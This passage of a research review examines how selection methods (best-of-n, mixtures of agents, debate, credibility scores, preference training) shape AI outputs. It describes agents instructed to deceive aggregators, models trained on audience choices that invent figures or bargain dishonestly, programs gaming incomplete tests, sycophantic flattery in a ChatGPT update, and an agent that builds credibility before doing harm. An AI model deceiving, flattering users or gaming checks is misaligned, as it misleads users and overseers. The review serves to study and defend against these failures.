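Another approach lowers the score of any answer the scorer may be unable to judge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network on typical answers to predict the scorer's internal features. Its predictions tend to be poor on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error from each answer's score. This is a form of pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious estimate of quality.

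The test used a small Llama model, the OASST scorer, and values of n up to 512. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Scorer with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
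| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The second network had trained only on GSM8K, but the penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder ones, ignoring the scorer worked best, so using its scores made the results worse there. In one case, the scorer ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Part of the improvement may come from format, because the penalty favours answers that end in the usual way. The penalty could also count against a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

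Sriraman and Block proved that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate. They also propose a variant for when n is too large. It penalises raising any answer's probability above a certain multiple of its probability under the original model. They prove that the variant's win rate doesn't decline as n grows, if the scorer is accurate enough when comparing typical pairs of answers.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how much it relies on the scorer for each query. It relies on the scorer more when few answers score near the maximum, because a high score may then mark a rare good answer, and less when many do. The method outperformed fixed strategies across a range of models and scorers on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

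### Checking the top of the ranking

A scorer can do well on average and still fail on the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones best-of-n selects. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. Gui and colleagues therefore measure tail calibration, which here means how often the highest-scoring answers are right compared with an average answer. If they are right less often than average, the operator should limit n.

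They applied this to public data on 13 scorers and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right more often than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With one scorer, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by 17.1 points in the worst case.

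Gui and colleagues then used half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. Compared with always using n = 32, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. Soft selection did about as well. How often the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one is a simpler measure than tail calibration, and it predicted where a limit would help almost as well. The spread of the scores alone predicted this no better than chance, because it doesn't show whether the high-scoring answers are right.

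These results suggest that decline is less common than the experiments by Yu and colleagues might imply. Gui and colleagues also tested four scorers on GSM8K, using answers from a Qwen model, and found no statistically clear decline up to n = 256. The risk seems to depend on the model, scorer and task. A test with 256 answers can't rule out a decline at larger n, because a flaw in the top 0.1% of answers has little effect until n is around 1,000.

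### From one win to lasting influence

No part of best-of-n seeks influence within a single query. The model writes each answer without seeing the others or their scores, and selection favours whatever the scorer overrates, which may be length, polished style or confidence. Favouring confidence can make the winning answers less well calibrated, as an earlier section explained. Best-of-n can therefore pick exaggerated answers without the desire to come first that may lead a forecaster to exaggerate in a winner-take-all contest.

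The effect can build up if the system trains on the winners. Suppose a model learns to imitate its best-of-n winners perfectly, so that each new answer is like an old winner. Best-of-n on the new model is then equivalent to best-of-n² on the old one, and after k rounds of training a single answer is like the best-scoring of n^k answers from the original model. In the example where the top 5% are wrong, training on the winners with n = 4, which looks like the ideal choice, raises accuracy from 45% to 62% after one round, but accuracy then falls to 39% after two rounds and 4% after three.

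This calculation assumes perfect imitation and a scorer that never changes. Hsu and colleagues list several methods that train models on best-of-n winners or to match the winners' distribution, but real training only approximates this. Developers can also retrain the scorer on fresh human judgements between rounds. Gao and colleagues calculate that in reinforcement learning, this retraining should reduce the damage from unusual answers but not the loss from ordinary noise. Models can also learn a simple bias, such as one based on length, without a separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that among models that learn directly from preferences, smaller ones relied more on length.

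The scorer's errors can also affect the models' weights. Suppose two models are equally good, with quality and error distributed as in the normal example, but the scorer adds 0.5 to every answer by model B because of B's style. If each model submits one answer, B wins 60% of the time. If each submits 50, B wins 71%, because a small bonus matters more among the highest scores.

Now suppose the system starts with equal weights, gives a model 1 point for each win, and updates the weights using Hedge with η = 0.1. After 100 queries, B would have about 88% of the weight if each model gives one answer per query, and about 99% if each gives 50. B's style would then largely replace A's, even though B's answers are no better.

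### Exact checks and incomplete tests

Some systems can check answers instead of estimating their quality. If the check is exact, increasing n never makes the result worse. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts, and the checker will find it.

Software tests come close to being a perfect scorer, but they rarely cover every case. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. If the system picks at random among the programs that pass, its pick will be correct five times in six, however large n is. Raising n makes it more likely that at least one program passes, so accuracy rises towards 83% but cannot exceed it.

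The same tests are much less useful on a harder problem. If only 0.1% of the programs are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, ten out of eleven passing programs will be wrong. With n = 10, the system will usually find nothing that passes and can report that it failed. With n = 500, it will almost always find something, and about 91% of the time it will deliver a faulty program that passed every test.

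An incomplete test can also affect training. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs will pass without solving the problem, and a model trained on passing programs could learn to write more like it. Hidden tests can catch such programs if they cover cases that the original tests missed. A proof checker leaves less room for this kind of error, because every step of the proof has to follow from the rules. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives, so a valid proof may still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

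## Mixtures of agents and the sway of a single answer

In a mixture of agents, several models answer, other models read their answers, and an aggregator writes the final answer. Unlike in best-of-n, no scorer decides which answer the user sees. An answer has influence only as far as the models that read it rely on it, so one misleading answer can sometimes outweigh several good ones.

### Influence through text

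A mixture-of-experts network has a router that multiplies each expert's output by a number. In the mixture of agents that Wang and colleagues proposed, a language model acts as both router and expert. There is no such number for each answer, so an operator can't look up afterwards how much each one counted.

Wang and colleagues estimated each proposed answer's influence on the aggregator from the wording the two shared. The aggregator's text tended to share more phrases with the answers that a GPT-4-based judge preferred. The aggregator also did much better when it wrote its own answer than when it only picked one of the proposals, so it was probably combining material from several.

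The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which the judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. After a correction for length, the mixture of six open models had a win rate of 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model at the time. The win rate measures the judge's preferences, so it doesn't show that the mixture's answers were true more often.

A model can be good at proposing answers and bad at combining them. When a Qwen model aggregated answers from WizardLM alone, the win rate was 63.8%. When WizardLM aggregated answers from all six models, it was 52.9%.

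### One deceptive agent

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when one agent tries to mislead the others. They used seven agents in three layers: three proposers, three more that read the proposers' answers, and an aggregator. The title refers to the doges of Venice, whom the republic chose through alternating votes and lotteries so that no family could control the result.

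One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The aggregator had no access to the passage and had to rely on the arguments of the three agents before it. The honest agents had the passage and the correct answer. The deceptive agents had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer and against the correct one. The table shows the system's accuracy with aggregators from the Llama 3.1 family.

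| Aggregator | Aggregator alone | All agents honest | 1 deceptive | 3 deceptive | 6 deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.7% | 98.2% | 71.8% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| 70 billion | 46.2% | 97.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% | 8.2% |
| 405 billion | 45.9% | 99.0% | 91.8% | 43.0% | 8.4% |

The two larger aggregators were much harder to mislead than the smallest, but three deceptive agents out of six made each aggregator less accurate than it would have been alone.

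A single deceptive agent did far more damage when each agent had only its own part of the passage. Mixtral alone had an accuracy of 37.9%. As the aggregator, it reached 92.8% with honest agents but only 44.3% when one agent in the second layer was deceptive. Removing that agent's answer raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though this also removed its part of the passage. The misleading argument therefore caused nearly all the harm, not the missing information.

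The position of the deceptive agents also mattered. With the 70-billion-parameter aggregator and full passages, accuracy was 23.2% when all three proposers were deceptive and 64.2% when all three second-layer agents were. This is surprising because the aggregator reads only the second layer. Wolf and colleagues explain that the deceptive second-layer agents had read honest answers first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When these agents had to ignore the honest answers, they did more harm than deceptive proposers.

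On AlpacaEval, one deceptive agent lowered the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, slightly below the 38.1% that the aggregator gets alone. Larger aggregators gave no extra protection on this test. The strongest deceptive agent, with 405 billion parameters, lowered the win rate by 11.3 points, while one with 8 billion lowered it by 7.0.

Wolf and colleagues told these agents to deceive, and nothing in the setup rewarded an agent for gaining influence. The experiments therefore show how much damage a deceptive agent can do, but not whether selection would produce one.

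### Defences that remove the odd one out

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences that need no correct answers or past scores:

- Dropout and vote: the aggregator answers several times, each time reading a different subset of the second layer's answers, and the most common result wins.
- Dropout and cluster: the aggregator again answers from different subsets. A program sorts the results into two groups by meaning, and the aggregator writes the final answer from the larger group.
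- Cluster and filter: the program sorts the second layer's answers themselves and removes the smaller group before the aggregator reads them.
- Cluster and prompt: the aggregator reads every answer, along with a note of which group it belongs to.

The table shows how they did against the strongest attack by a single agent in each test. Two of them weren't suitable for open-ended answers.

| Defence | QuALITY accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
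|---|---|---|
| No deceptive agent | 92% | 49.2% |
| No defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Dropout and vote | 61% | – |
| Dropout and cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster and filter | 82% | 50.2% |
| Cluster and prompt | 55% | – |

Hiding the unusual answer from the aggregator helped much more than telling the aggregator which answer was unusual. But with three answers in the second layer, this filtering removes whichever is least like the other two. It would also remove a correct answer that disagreed with two wrong ones, and two deceptive agents that argued for the same thing could get the honest agent's answer removed. The tests had only one deceptive agent, the case that suits these defences best.

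### Whether correct answers win a discussion

Honest agents can also mislead one another. Researchers usually study this in "multi-agent debate", in which models read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote.

The number of agents giving an answer can influence a model more than whether the answer is right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the answers of four other agents and controlled how many were correct. Its accuracy was 5.6% when none were correct and only 14.0% with one, but rose to 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

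Repetition alone may be enough to sway a model. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a repeated wrong answer with no speaker attached swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a wrong answer from one named speaker. After switching from a correct answer, models assigned the wrong one an average probability of 0.92.

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, especially after a discussion. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by only 5.5 in those that ended with a right one. In an extreme case from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model called Ministral averaged 98.1% confidence after debating hard arithmetic problems but was right only 14.4% of the time. An aggregator would gain little by trusting the most confident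 agent.

Telling agents to aim for the truth doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the prompt promised agents a payoff for correct answers, but they abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without the promise, and in many cases more often.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Each team was three copies of one small open model. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But after debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control. A user who took unanimity as a sign of reliability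 would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents after they read the others' answers but before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one when interrupted, compared with 22% in the control. Much of the reasoning that followed seems to have justified a choice the model had already made. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 52% compared with 35%.

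### When discussion helps

Reading other agents' answers does correct some errors. Hao and colleagues studied agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, they found that wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to a correct answer in 40% of cases, while correct agents switched to a wrong one in 32%. On questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.9% after they read each other's reasoning and 42.2% after they reconsidered alone.

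However, the final vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions with either method. Reading the other agents' reasoning corrected 107 wrong votes but made 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more text.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can win over the rest. It has three rates:

- c is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
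- a is the chance that such an agent then adopts that answer as its own.
- γ (gamma) is the rate at which agents who see disagreement move to the correct answer, minus the rate at which they move away from it.

When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who hold the correct answer by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. The minority grows by 27% a round at first if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time.

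Experiments with nine language models fitted this pattern. Discussion improved less on a vote the further a team was above its threshold, and improved more when the instructions asked agents to answer honestly. In a follow-up experiment, forcing agents to state the majority's answer every time removed almost all of the gain. Switching off step-by-step reasoning increased the gain, because reasoning models were more likely to adopt the majority's answer as their own.

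Larger and newer models may be harder to sway. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters gave in to a wrong majority 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models with 4 billion or fewer. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, debated opinion questions and ended with the option they started with in 92% to 97% of cases. These questions have no correct answers, so we can't tell whether such models would also ignore a good argument.

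### Teams that compromise

A discussion can also give the best member too little influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let a team of four models talk for four rounds and then took a vote. The table compares the team with its best single member on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. The fourth column gives the results when the prompt told the team which member had the most expertise on each problem.

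| Benchmark | Best member | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

When these teams knew which member was the expert, they did better than any single member, but they still missed many problems that one of their members could solve. In practice, a system would have to predict which member was the expert, and it could try using each member's track record on similar problems.

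In group exercises from psychology, such as ranking the most useful items after a shipwreck, telling the team which member was the expert often didn't help. In the transcripts, the other members tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse, which may explain the result.

The same habit protected teams from sabotage. When one member was told to push the worst possible ranking, the team's result was barely worse. This seems to conflict with the findings of Wolf and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Every member of a ranking team could judge the items itself, whereas the aggregator in the QuALITY test knew only what the other agents wrote about the passage. An aggregator that can check the question for itself is probably safer.

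### Adding a track record

The credibility scores of Ebrahimi and colleagues give a team of agents the memory that an ordinary mixture lacks. One judge model, GPT-4o mini, sets the team's reward, from −1 to 1, and estimates each agent's share of the contribution. The published update rule is

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

In the worked examples, however, the numbers fit a slightly different rule, which first subtracts the average contribution (1/N for a team of N) from the agent's own. On one question, a team of five gave a wrong answer and got a reward of −1. The credibility of an agent with 40% of the contribution fell from 0.403 to 0.395, while that of an agent with no contribution rose from 0.484 to 0.494. An agent therefore gains credibility by having more influence than average when the judge approves of the team's answer, and less than average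 when it doesn't.

The coordinator, a language model that writes the final answer, receives these scores along with the agents' answers. It can now use stored scores, rather than the text alone, to judge which agents to trust, but it still decides how to interpret them.

In the main tests, where three of the five agents were adversaries, adding credibility scores to the coordinator improved performance in almost every combination of model, task and communication pattern, usually by 5 to 25 percentage points. The largest gain was 51 points, on research questions that have no single correct answer and are graded by a rating instead of accuracy. In one case, performance fell by 7 points.

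Credibility scoring kept accuracy near 31% on a set of mathematics and statistics questions when the team included one to four adversaries, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. But on grade-school mathematics, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in measuring contributions, which sometimes gave adversaries too much credibility.

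### If the judge is wrong

The team's accuracy depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their best team's accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini often rewarded faulty code on a programming benchmark. In a sample of 50 programming problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved only 12% to 16%.

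The judge may also have misread who influenced whom in the worked example above. One agent gave the team's wrong answer throughout, yet kept the highest credibility in the team. The agent whose credibility fell from 0.403 to 0.395 had started with the right answer, but the judge attributed 40% of the mistake to it.

These errors are accidental, but if well-written arguments could persuade the judge, it would be biased in favour of persuasive agents. Suppose an agent in a team of five always has 40% of the contribution, rewards are 1 or −1, and η is 0.1. Under the rule that fits the worked examples, its credibility rises by 2% when the judge approves of the team's answer and falls by 2% otherwise. If the team is right 40% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, the agent's credibility will typically fall from 0.5 to about 0.33 over 100 queries. If the judge also accepts a third of the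 wrong answers, it will typically rise to about 0.73.

An agent that behaves well only until it has high credibility would be hard to stop, for the reasons given in the section on spending a good record. In this example, 30 approved answers would raise its credibility from 0.5 to 0.9. Each harmful answer the judge caught would then lower its credibility by only 2%, so even if the judge caught every one, it would take about 30 to bring the agent back to 0.5.

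Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test such an agent, and they warn that more sophisticated adversaries than theirs might escape detection. They noticed that adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer after misleading others. The adversaries may have been trying to hide, or the honest agents may have persuaded them.

Batra and colleagues found that a stated record of reliability swayed all three of their models more than a professional title did. This is useful if the system supplies an accurate record. But an agent that can write such a claim into its own answer might gain the same influence without having earned it, although no experiment described here tested this.

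### Sampling one strong model several times

An operator can avoid the problem of persuasive outsiders by taking every answer from one model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, propose Self-MoA, in which a single strong model answers several times and an aggregator combines its answers. On AlpacaEval, combining six answers from WizardLM gave a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of six different models with the same aggregator and 53.1% for WizardLM alone.

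This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that answers from six different models did better than six answers from one model, by 61.3% to 56.7%. The difference probably comes from which model gave the six answers, as Li and colleagues suspected. The 56.7% matches the original paper's result for a Qwen model as the proposer. The same paper lists 63.8% for WizardLM, which is higher than the 61.3% for six different models.

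Mixing models makes the answers more varied but often lowers their average quality. Li and colleagues measured quality and diversity in about 70 mixtures for each of three benchmarks and found that both helped. On MATH, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality went with a gain of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for diversity. Quality also mattered more on the other two benchmarks.

Combining different models helps most when they are about equally good. Adding a second model of similar ability to a combination of 30 answers from one model raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test by around 2%, while adding one five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

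Self-MoA relies heavily on past scores because the operator must first pick the strong model. Li and colleagues tested this with three small models, each best at one of three tasks: general knowledge, code and mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks, with the same aggregator throughout.

| Who proposes the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best model overall, six times | 59.7% |
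| The best mixture of different models | 60.0% |
| The best model for each task, six times | 62.7% |

Keeping a record for each task therefore added about three points, provided the system could identify which task a question belonged to. With only an overall record, mixing models did slightly better.

Self-MoA also gives one model all the influence over the aggregator's input. On AlpacaEval, WizardLM got that position because a GPT-4-based judge rated its answers highly. If a judge overrates a model because of its style, every answer the aggregator receives will share that style and the model's weaknesses, with no other model's answer to contradict them.

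## What happens when models are trained on being chosen

A router or judge that favors a certain style can only choose among the answers it receives. If developers train the models on those choices, the answers start to change, and a trait that was rare in every model can become common.

### How a rare habit spreads

Suppose a model writes two answers to each query, someone picks one, and the developer trains the model to write like the winners. Let x be the share of answers with some trait, such as an invented statistic, and let q be the chance that an answer with the trait beats one without it. A winner has the trait if both answers had it, which has probability x², or if only one had it and won, which has probability 2x(1 − x)q. If the model imitates the winners perfectly, these add up to

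new share = x + x(1 − x)(2q − 1).

The trait spreads if q, the rate at which answers with the trait beat answers without it, is above one half. If 2% of answers contain an invented statistic and those answers beat the others 70% of the time, the share rises to 2.8% after one round of training and 41% after ten. A single round can't more than double the share, even if answers with the trait always win.

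Developers can get a similar result without training on individual choices. They can test several versions of a model and release the one that wins most often, or rewrite the instructions of an agent that keeps losing.

### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

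GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. At least two were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each member read two messages, wrote down thoughts about them, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou trained models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. Text feedback also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

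GPT-4o then checked the test messages for misconduct. In the sales task, it flagged pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading. In speeches and posts, it counted any figure that wasn't in the source as disinformation. The other checks looked for populist phrases such as "take back" and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The misconduct figures are relative changes, mostly from low starting rates. The sales, vote share and engagement figures are percentage points above 50% in contests between the trained model and its untrained version. A "6.3% increase in sales" therefore means the trained model won 56.3% of the sales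 contests. Total sales couldn't rise, because every customer had to buy one of the two products.

The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs, while the table lists each win rate next to the misconduct from the same run.

| Task, model and training | Contests won | Misconduct | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
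| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
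| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches per thousand. Repeated checks of the same untrained model varied by more than that, flagging between 17.6 and 25.4 pitches per thousand. The rise in Qwen's social-media disinformation is much larger and more consistent, from about 17 posts per thousand to 48. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78.

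In the last row, Llama won more contests while inventing fewer figures. In the sales task, Qwen's win rate barely moved, reaching 50.1% with rejection fine-tuning, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

### What the misconduct contributed

The misconduct that the detector found can't explain most of the trained models' success. With text feedback, Llama made misleading pitches 0.32 percentage points more often. Even if all of those extra pitches had won, instead of half of them, they would have added only 0.16 points to a gain of 5.9. By the same calculation, misconduct in Qwen's social-media posts accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. The models mostly became more persuasive in other ways, and the misconduct looks like a side effect.

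The increase in Qwen's disinformation is also too large for simple copying to explain. If a model that invents figures in 1.66% of posts learned to imitate its winning posts exactly, it would invent them in at most 3.3%, even if posts with invented figures always won. Qwen reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. It may have learned a more vivid, specific style from the winning posts and then filled in details that the source didn't provide.

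El and Zou compared the two kinds of trained model with each other and with the untrained models, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

### Simulated people and automated detectors

The link between winning and misconduct depends partly on who is choosing. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, by 3.7 to 7.4 points on average depending on the task and method. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, social-media disinformation rose by only 9.2%, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

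El and Zou also tested one trained model, the Llama model trained with text feedback, on 38 people. Participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them. The result suggests that persuasiveness carried over to real readers, but participants weren't asked to check any claims, and El and Zou didn't repeat the test for speeches or posts.

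Other research gives some support to simulated audiences. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a test on 70 experiments with representative US samples as a compelling result, though it lists bias, sycophancy and a lack of diversity among the problems still to solve. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which is that changing what simulated users see can also change who they implicitly are. For example, a pitch that mentions luxury materials might lead the language model to play a richer customer, making the pitch seem more persuasive than it is. The biographies in El and Zou's study may limit this effect, but they leave a lot unspecified.

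The detectors also have weaknesses. Human annotators agreed with four of the detectors on 18 of 20 examples each, and with the unsafe encouragement detector on 16. Twenty examples are too few to measure the false alarm rate when misconduct is rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean messages, about half of a measured misconduct rate of 2% would be false alarms. The disinformation detector wrongly flags correct figures that the model memorized from other sources, and it misses false claims that contain no numbers.

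### Related experiments from 2026

Bargaining gives a more direct test, because a negotiator can profit from a lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3-8B model on its own payoff. The model came to bargain harder and less honestly, whether or not it held the private information, even though the reward had no term for deception and the training penalised moving far from the original model. When both sides trained together, they settled into one-sided deals that lowered their combined gains.

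Agents can also adapt without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. In a setting that permitted deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more deceptive claims. But deception was already close to universal before the agents adapted. Even without permission to deceive, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-turn sessions. GPT-4o acted as both the client who chose the winner and the auditor who counted the lies, so its blind spots could have affected both measurements.

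A third experiment found no such increase. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which customer-service agents have a business reason to deny people something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the agent answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, so that ignorance can't explain a later denial.

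When the researchers used this test for training, rewards that favoured the business didn't raise the rate of lying by more than chance could explain, while training for honesty lowered it significantly. The result may differ from the bargaining study's because these customers could look up the company's policy and the facts of their case, which made lying to them less useful.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

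The best-documented case in a deployed product involves a single model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

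A small change in the weight given to user approval can reverse which answer training reinforces. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the accurate answer is ahead by 0.02. If it counts for 40%, the flattering one is ahead by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

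OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the update. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, a trial that measures approval is unlikely to catch a fault that comes from training on approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response.

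The evidence is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the reward signals or how much each change contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. In an earlier post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

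### Competing for votes on a leaderboard

Makers of language models also compete for votes on Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes were used to train the RouteLLM router. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies had tested many unreleased models there and could choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

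Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates quality for the same reason best-of-n does. If 27 equally good variants are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputes the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes come in. It objects that a larger figure, over 100 points, came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how widely the variants' scores would differ. Picking the top scorer from 50 equally good variants would, on average, give a boost of about 11 points if each score had a standard error of 5 points.

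New votes remove only the part of the lead that came from luck. If one variant appeals more to voters, perhaps because it flatters them, it stays ahead however many votes arrive. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". The benefit depends on how well those preferences track the quality that people want from a model.

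Llama 4 is the clearest example of a maker adapting to the votes. Willison quotes LMArena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public release separately and tightened its rules.

Training on data from the site can also help. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from learning what the judge likes and how much came from learning to answer such questions better.

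Access to this data was uneven. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. A model that wins votes can therefore appear in more contests, which gives its maker more data to train on. The scores correct for how often each model appears, but makers still receive unequal amounts of data.

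Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena, now called Arena, also has an interest, because it sells evaluation services to the makers of the models it ranks.

### What has changed in the rankings

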